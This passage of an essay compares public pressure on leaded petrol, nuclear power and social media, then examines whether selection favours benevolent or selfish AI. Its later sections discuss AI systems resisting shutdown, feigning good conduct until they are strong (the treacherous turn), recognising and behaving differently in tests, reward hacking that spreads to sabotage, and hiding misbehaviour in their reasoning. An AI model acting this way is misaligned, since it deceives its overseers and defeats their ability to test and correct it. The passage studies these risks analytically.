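Opinion has since moved back towards nuclear power. In Gallup's polls, 44 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to aim to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, and Belgium's parliament repealed a law requiring the country to phase out nuclear power. In early 2026 the company that ran the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another site. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to reopen, partly to supply data centres.

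Nuclear power had been safer than coal all along, so its death rate can't explain the change. People had come to worry more about climate change, imported gas and rising demand for electricity. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) found that people who learned that a technology was more useful often judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about the risk. If AI becomes very useful, people may come to think it is safer than it is.

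### Social media and the market for attention

Social media companies earn money from advertising, so their software favours posts it predicts a person will respond to. From 2017 Facebook's ranking system gave a reaction emoji, including the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". Posts that made people angry therefore reached more readers. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. According to internal documents that The Washington Post described a year later, users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. Facebook had been spreading harmful posts for little or no commercial gain, and only Facebook had the data to discover this.

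A person can use an app every day and still wish it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered more than 1,000 American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students kept their accounts, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would cover both the participants and other students at their university. On average, users would pay $28 to have this whole group, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have it leave Instagram.

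If being free of the app together counts as zero, the average user's position works out as follows.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everybody else uses it, but this student doesn't | −$87 | −$57 |

Over four weeks, using TikTok is worth an average of $59 more to a student than being the only one to leave, so students stay. The company sees satisfied customers, although the average student would be $28 better off if TikTok disappeared from campus. Some users did like the apps. The result goes further than polls in which people distrust AI while using it, because the product itself causes the harm that people suffer when they refuse it. A similar trap could develop if everyone else used an AI system to write job applications and essays.

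### What the companies knew

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook, soon renamed Meta, replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on most other problems, struggling teenagers more often said Instagram helped than hurt. Both points were fair, and the surveys could not establish cause and effect. However, outsiders could not have done better research, because they did not have the data.

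Independent experiments suggest that social media does adults a small amount of harm on average. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in their well-being. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health got worse when Facebook reached their college. Researchers still disagree about how much social media contributed to the rise in depression among teenagers. The legal response may therefore have been too weak, too strong, or directed at the wrong features.

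### The trials and settlements of 2026

In October 2023, 42 state attorneys general took legal action against Meta, alleging that it had knowingly built addictive features for children while assuring the public that its platforms were safe (The Roanoke Star, *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, 2023). The first private case to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and said the companies had known of the danger without warning users. The jury awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent.

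Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to ignore the posts and videos the woman had seen, so her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless feeds. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, they had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness. The jury also saw an internal Meta document about winning over "tweens" and figures showing that 11-year-olds were especially likely to return to Instagram, whose official minimum age is 13 (both quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026)). The judge later refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict.

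| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles jury, March | $6 million from Meta and YouTube |
| New Mexico child-safety case | $375 million from a jury in March, $942 million in total by October |
| Meta and 47 states, with several territories, August | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years |
| Meta and Texas, August | $1 billion |
| TikTok and Alabama, September | $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states settle |

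IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case* gives the New Mexico total. The $25 billion in its title is for Facebook's handling of personal data, not harm to children, and Meta is appealing.

The August settlement ended a trial shortly before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that under-18s in the participating states will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift. The apps will also block them between midnight and 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours, and hide like counts. Teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised recommendations.

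These are real changes to the product, and they reduce the time that Meta sells to advertisers. But they leave much of the design in place. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the agreement does not address infinite scroll and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. An independent auditor will get access to internal data, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The payment is also small relative to Meta's revenue. *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (Korea Times, 2026) puts that revenue at $201 billion in 2025, so the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, comes to about 0.85 per cent of it per year.

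The most unusual part of the agreement deals with competition. Meta argues that teenagers who reach their limit on one app open another, so it will pay roughly $5 billion of the total only if rivals accept similar limits and make comparable payments. If they do, Meta's own two-hour limit falls to one hour. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) describes the condition as a way to reduce Meta's loss if competitors don't follow. The condition also addresses the problem in the race models, where a careful company loses business to a hasty one, because it gives the states a financial reason to press Meta's rivals to be careful too.

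Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls Meta's offer a bounty to officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. She objects that the people affected by such private deals, including children, have no chance to challenge them. She also finds TikTok's promises to Alabama fairly weak compared with Meta's. If other states accept TikTok's terms, the common standard could be lower than the one Meta agreed to.

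By early November YouTube and TikTok had not joined Meta's agreement. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026) reports that all three companies were suing to block a state law that would ban autoplay and personalised feeds for under-16s from January 2027. Meta had agreed to let teenagers switch those features off, but it went to court when California tried to ban them.

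The public might have learned more from further trials, but Meta and Snap both settled the second Los Angeles case within days of its planned opening. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. A settlement can therefore compensate one victim but make it harder for the next to prove what the company knew.

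### The three technologies compared

| | Leaded petrol | Nuclear power | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 72 years from the first deaths to the final American road ban, 97 to the last country's | Days or months after an accident | Almost five years from the 2021 leak to the first verdict |
| Visibility | Obvious in factories, invisible in children | Accidents are obvious, radiation deaths mostly statistical | Heavy use is obvious, its effect on health is disputed |
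| Who is harmed | Everyone, especially children | Workers, neighbours and evacuees | Users, and people who feel they can't leave |
| Who holds the data | Mainly the industry until the 1960s | Operators, regulators and outside scientists | The platforms |

Pressure came fastest where outsiders could detect a problem for themselves. Scientists as far away as Sweden detected Chernobyl's radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. But people learned what leaded petrol was doing only after scientists without industry funding measured it, and they learned what Facebook knew only when an employee leaked its documents. Severity seems to have mattered less, since leaded petrol probably did more damage than the other two combined and was the slowest to go.

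On most of these measures, today's chatbots resemble social media. The developer keeps the records of conversations, users like the feature that may harm them, and the problems chatbots may cause also have many other causes. When an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, the incident is more like a reactor accident, because it leaves evidence outside the developer's control and frightens people who have never used the agent.

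### How far the comparison goes

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they make public pressure look less effective than it usually is. Companies also drop dangerous products before anyone is hurt, but few people write histories of those. People have even responded quickly to some slow, invisible dangers. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in aerosol cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Americans bought far fewer aerosols, and the government banned most uses of the gases in sprays in 1978. The damage fell on the whole world, but independent scientists had the evidence early, and shoppers could switch to a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant for little or no extra money.

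A fair test would start with a list of new technologies, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, and count how often pressure corrected them in time. Three cases can show how pressure fails, but not how often. They also can't establish what caused the outcomes. Without catalytic converters, leaded petrol might have lasted as long even if the research had been honest, and American utilities might have stopped ordering reactors even without Three Mile Island.

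Public pressure could also be less reliable for AI than for these three products, because an AI can make the case for its own acceptance. With leaded petrol and nuclear power, companies had to reassure worried motorists and argue with county officials who wanted a reactor shut. Social media software chooses what people see, but it ranks other people's words. A chatbot talks directly and in private to the people whose acceptance it needs, and can adjust what it tells each of them. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, some users protested because of how the model had talked to them. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, so this could have happened even if the model did not want defenders.

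## Whether rewarded behaviour reflects what the system aims at

Crash ratings worked so well partly because a car can't behave better in a crash test than it does on the road. Emissions tests were easier to cheat. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an official test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. Regulators meant to reward clean engines, but they rewarded engines that were clean in a laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its model behaves well in general or only in situations that resemble the ones people score.

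Social acceptance rewards conduct, so it may favour systems with a benevolent disposition or systems that have merely learned where good conduct pays.

### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will tend to make AI systems selfish. He starts from biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some leave more copies than others. AI agents meet these conditions without genes because companies adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules, developers copy traits from one model to the next, and some agents spread while others fall out of use.

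Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. If copies keep the trait unchanged, it reduces to

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents will break a rule if nobody would notice, and that these agents leave 1.1 copies each while the others leave 1. The rule-breakers' share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation and to about 95 per cent in 30.

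His next premise is that competition weakens human choice. A company whose AI has written good advertisements for a year stops checking each one. Later it gives the AI broad goals instead of detailed instructions, and eventually a budget and authority over other AIs. Companies that still check everything fall behind. People still formally decide which systems to keep, but they choose the ones that keep them in business.

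Selfish traits then win, according to Hendrycks. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it. An agent that is hard to switch off outlasts one that is easy to switch off. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

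Hall expected repeated dealings to make AIs honest. Hendrycks replies that repeated dealings protect people only while they have something to offer, and that much more capable AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. He doesn't expect punishment to remove the problem either. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations, but it survives because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

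However, his definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed, even if the AI doesn't know the worker exists. Selfishness in this sense is much easier to predict than seeking power over people, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds became meek because breeders killed dogs that attacked people or refused to breed from them. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Neither does the Price equation, because w counts copies regardless of why anyone made them.

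This kind of deliberate selection is domestication, which biologists usually identify by whether people control an animal's reproduction. By that test today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since breeders made some dogs aggressive on purpose and an army could do the same with AI. They also point out that developers borrow features from unrelated models and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes within a line of descent.

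Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could well become domineering and resist being switched off, but only if they began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. They compare such systems to domestic animals that go feral, escaping and breeding in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plainer summary of the argument, Boudry (2025) says that the work left him more worried about evolutionary scenarios and Friederich less worried, although Friederich still fears other routes to disaster.

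The dispute depends on whether competition weakens human choice. In an appendix, Hendrycks argues that people who build AI under competitive pressure mostly select whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already counts as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that even in a ruthless market, people who can foresee trouble do the selecting, and that customers, regulators and liability law made flying and nuclear power safer.

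Their example of airlines competing by publishing their safety records is weaker than they think, because regulators and accident investigators did more to make flying safe than competition for passengers did. Regulators and investigators are foresighted people too, so the comparison with domestication still holds, but it depends on institutions that AI mostly lacks.

Breeders can also stay in control and still get traits they didn't want. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. OpenAI chose its GPT-4o update deliberately, and the updated model flattered users. In El and Zou's experiments, most models became more deceptive when trained to win customers and votes. Domestication explains why early AI systems are obliging, but it gives much less reason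 to expect them to be honest when buyers can't check.

### When selection rewards helping people

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when that would be true.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage is a family of AI systems with the same design, such as all the copies of one company's model. During each cycle of training and release, a share f of the copies spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call these copies aligned. The other copies are self-directed and put all their resources into spreading.

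With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, for example because of a flaw in its software. People then restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Restoration by people gives a copy h_H successors, and every copy also gets h_A successors through its lineage's own ability to recover. In a normal cycle a self-directed copy has m successors and an aligned one has m(1 − c). The lineage's long-run growth rate is

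I(f) = p·log[h_A + (1 − s)·h_H + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p)·log[m(1 − f·c)]

Here r = 2s − 1 measures how strongly people favour aligned copies. It is 0 if they can't tell them from misaligned ones and 1 if they never make a mistake. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds, so one total failure wipes out all of a lineage's earlier growth.

Suppose aligned copies make people richer, so people can restore twice as many failed systems. If people help all lineages alike, h_H doubles for every lineage, including those that did nothing for anyone. When r is 0, f drops out of the first part of the formula and only reduces growth in the second. Selection then favours lineages that provide no service, however much the service benefits everyone. Subscribers had the same reason not to pay for a safeguard that mostly protected strangers.

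Help aimed at aligned copies changes this. If s is above one half, the share of aligned copies that grows fastest is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or the nearest limit if this is below 0 or above 1. The term p/c is the value of good conduct as insurance against failures. The next term subtracts the help that self-directed copies get by mistake, and the last subtracts the lineage's ability to recover without people. The table applies the formula with p = 0.05 and c = 0.10.

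| How often people judge correctly (s) | No self-recovery | Self-recovery at 20% of human help | Self-recovery at 40% of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% aligned | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with perfect judges and complete dependence, only half the copies serve people, because serving them puts a copy at a disadvantage in every normal cycle and benefits it only after a failure. Rarer failures weaken the incentive further. With p at 0.02, good conduct disappears once a lineage's own recovery reaches about 20 per cent of what people provide, however accurately people judge.

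People can do better by also rewarding aligned copies in normal cycles. If the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal growth, every copy becomes aligned once r·B is at least c. With 90 per cent accuracy, for example, a reward of 12.5 per cent offsets a loss of 10 per cent. This restates the optimistic forecast that customers will recognise good conduct and pay enough for it.

The incentive may not last. A lineage can invest in its own means of recovery, or there may be so many AI systems that each gets too little help from people for it to matter. People may also stop checking whom they help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. If they help indiscriminately and good conduct reduces copying by 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of fully aligned copies to self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its initial value over 50 normal cycles.

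Early systems fit the hopeful version of the model best, since they still rely on people for repairs, electricity and money. But people may not give that help to the systems that behave well. The users who persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, for example, wanted its warmth, and a system can be warm without behaving well.

Lo and Zhao also model punishment. People who judge a copy self-directed cut its growth by a fraction π, but they misjudge one copy in ten. Genuine service slows a copy's growth by 10 per cent, while merely looking aligned slows it by 15 per cent and always prevents punishment. Genuine copies grow fastest when π is 0.3, but pretenders overtake them when it is 0.9, because pretenders are never punished and some genuine copies are. Genuine copies grow fastest only when π is between about 0.12 and 0.56.

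By the same formulas, halving the rate of mistakes to one in 20 would let genuine copies outgrow pretenders at any penalty above about 0.11. In this example, better judgement helps genuine copies more than harsher punishment does. But this result depends on the costs Lo and Zhao chose for their illustration. If pretending cost less than genuine service, pretenders would outgrow genuine copies at every penalty.

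The model can't show what a system aims at, because Lo and Zhao define alignment by behaviour alone. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody knows the real values of p or h_A. They also assume that copies of one model act independently. If all copies acted alike in each cycle, mixing the two kinds of behaviour would bring no advantage, and selection would generally favour using only one of them.

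### The treacherous turn

Pretenders in Lo and Zhao's model have a trait that spreads, and they don't plan anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system that pretends on purpose. While it is weak, it cooperates, and it may cooperate more convincingly as it gets smarter. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it pursues its own aims. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.

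The Alignment Forum's page *Treacherous Turn* gives several reasons why a system that cooperates while weak might stop once it is strong. Trade and cooperation may serve its aims better until it can take what it needs by force. It also has reason to seem friendly until it can prevent its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. Almost any aim gives a system a reason to stay in operation with that aim intact, even if it hates no one and doesn't value survival for its own sake.

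This partly answers Boudry and Friederich's objection that the argument may be circular, since a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. The objection is fair against the claim that selection creates selfishness. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose system might have got its unwanted aim from a mistake in training, a possibility Boudry and Friederich leave outside the scope of their paper.

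Bayes' rule shows how little a clean record may reveal about such a system. It gives the probability that a system is of a certain kind after people have seen its record:

P(kind | record) = P(kind) × P(record | kind) / P(record)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has an 80 per cent chance of being benevolent, a 10 per cent chance of being careless, and a 10 per cent chance of concealing other aims. A benevolent model passes every test, and so does a concealing one, because it knows what the testers want. A careless model fails one test in 20. The model then passes 100 tests in a row.

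| Kind of system | Chance of passing each test | Probability before testing | Probability after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 100% | 80% | 88.8% |
| Careless | 95% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Concealing other aims | 100% | 10% | 11.1% |

The tests almost rule out carelessness. But the benevolent kind is still eight times as likely as the concealing kind, as it was before the tests, and that ratio would stay the same however many more tests the system passed. The chance of concealment rises slightly, because carelessness has been almost ruled out.

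The result depends on perfect concealment. If systems of the concealing kind slipped up in one test out of 100, the probability that a system was of that kind would fall to about 4 per cent after it passed 100 tests and below 0.1 per cent after 500. Early systems make plenty of mistakes, so their records are probably some evidence of what they aim at. Bostrom worries that a more capable system would slip up less often, which would make its record less informative when the danger was greater.

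The reader also has to supply the starting probability for the calculation. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that ordinary training methods would produce a system that fakes good behaviour to gain power, if the system was sophisticated enough to do so. This is one person's judgement, and a record of good behaviour can't refute it, though such a record isn't evidence of faking either.

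### Models that recognise tests

A model can deliberately behave differently in a test only if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they have found considerable evidence of it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models, all now more than a year old, to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

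In September 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment with OpenAI. The two organisations trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The models then acted covertly far less often in tests, but in the reasoning they wrote before answering, they remarked more often that somebody seemed to be testing them.

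The researchers edited the models' reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. The models acted covertly more often when the edits made them less aware of a test, and less often when the edits made them more aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from this awareness. They also found that awareness had risen during an OpenAI training run meant to improve general ability, before any training against covert actions, so a developer may increase it without trying to.

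Anthropic reported something similar in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month. Its researchers found patterns in the model's internal activity linked to recognising artificial situations. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic still judged that the model had become safer, so this recognition seemed to explain only part of its good results.

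By February 2026, models' awareness of being tested was hindering outside testing. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo found so much of this awareness in early tests that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without a lot more work. Anthropic's later work on Claude Mythos Preview found internal signs that the model sometimes suspected a test without mentioning it. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore underestimates how often it suspects one.

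A model can recognise that it is being tested without having bad aims. Learner drivers know that the examiner is watching, and most still drive safely after they pass. Many AI tests are also so contrived that any intelligent reader would notice. The worrying evidence is that models behave differently when researchers alter what they believe about being tested, though so far their behaviour has changed only partly. This suggests that these models have some tendency to behave well when they don't suspect a test, and a stronger one when they do.

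### Reasons to expect good conduct to spread

Training a model on particular answers often changes its behaviour far beyond those answers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave people. This broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

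In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and fake good intentions elsewhere. When told that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

In both experiments, nearly identical rewarded conduct led to different tendencies, depending on what the conduct meant in context. This makes it harder to infer aims from behaviour, but developers control much of the context and may be able to influence which tendencies develop. If a model can generalise from careless code to malice, it may also generalise from many examples of honest help to honesty in situations that nobody tested. The need for social acceptance could then produce a benevolent disposition, as in the optimistic forecast. But most of this evidence is about bad conduct spreading,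 and researchers measured the wider tendencies with further tests.

Boudry adds that AI designers have an advantage over animal breeders. Domestic cattle still fight for their lives after thousands of years of breeding, because their ancestors evolved to survive. Designers could aim for machines with no instinct for self-preservation. That seems possible in principle, but today's language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lie, scheme and don't want to die, so developers have some of these tendencies to train out.

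Another hope is that more intelligent systems will discover what is right and do it. Hendrycks points out that this requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AIs will act on them. People often know what is right and do something else. Greater intelligence might also lead an AI to a moral theory that is bad for people, for example by concluding that digital minds could produce more happiness with the same resources.

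### Looking inside the model

Tests that examine a model's internal activity could distinguish a benevolent system from one that behaves the same way but conceals other aims, which no number of behavioural tests could do. In the earlier example, suppose an internal test detects 80 per cent of models that conceal other aims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of benevolent ones. If the model that passed 100 tests also passes this one, the probability that it is concealing something falls from 11 to about 2.6 per cent. If the test flags it, the probability rises to about 67 per cent.

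Researchers have had some success in finding hidden aims in AI systems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to please the system that scored it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The exercise was easier than real life in one important way, because the teams knew there was something to find.

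An internal test can also lose its value if developers train models to pass it. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI experiment from 2025 in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Training against signals from inside the model could have the same effect, because developers would then be rewarding those signals too.

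Developers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training. But if a model fails those tests, they can't simply train it until it passes. They have to find out what caused the problem, and perhaps go back to an earlier version and train it differently, while their competitors keep releasing models.
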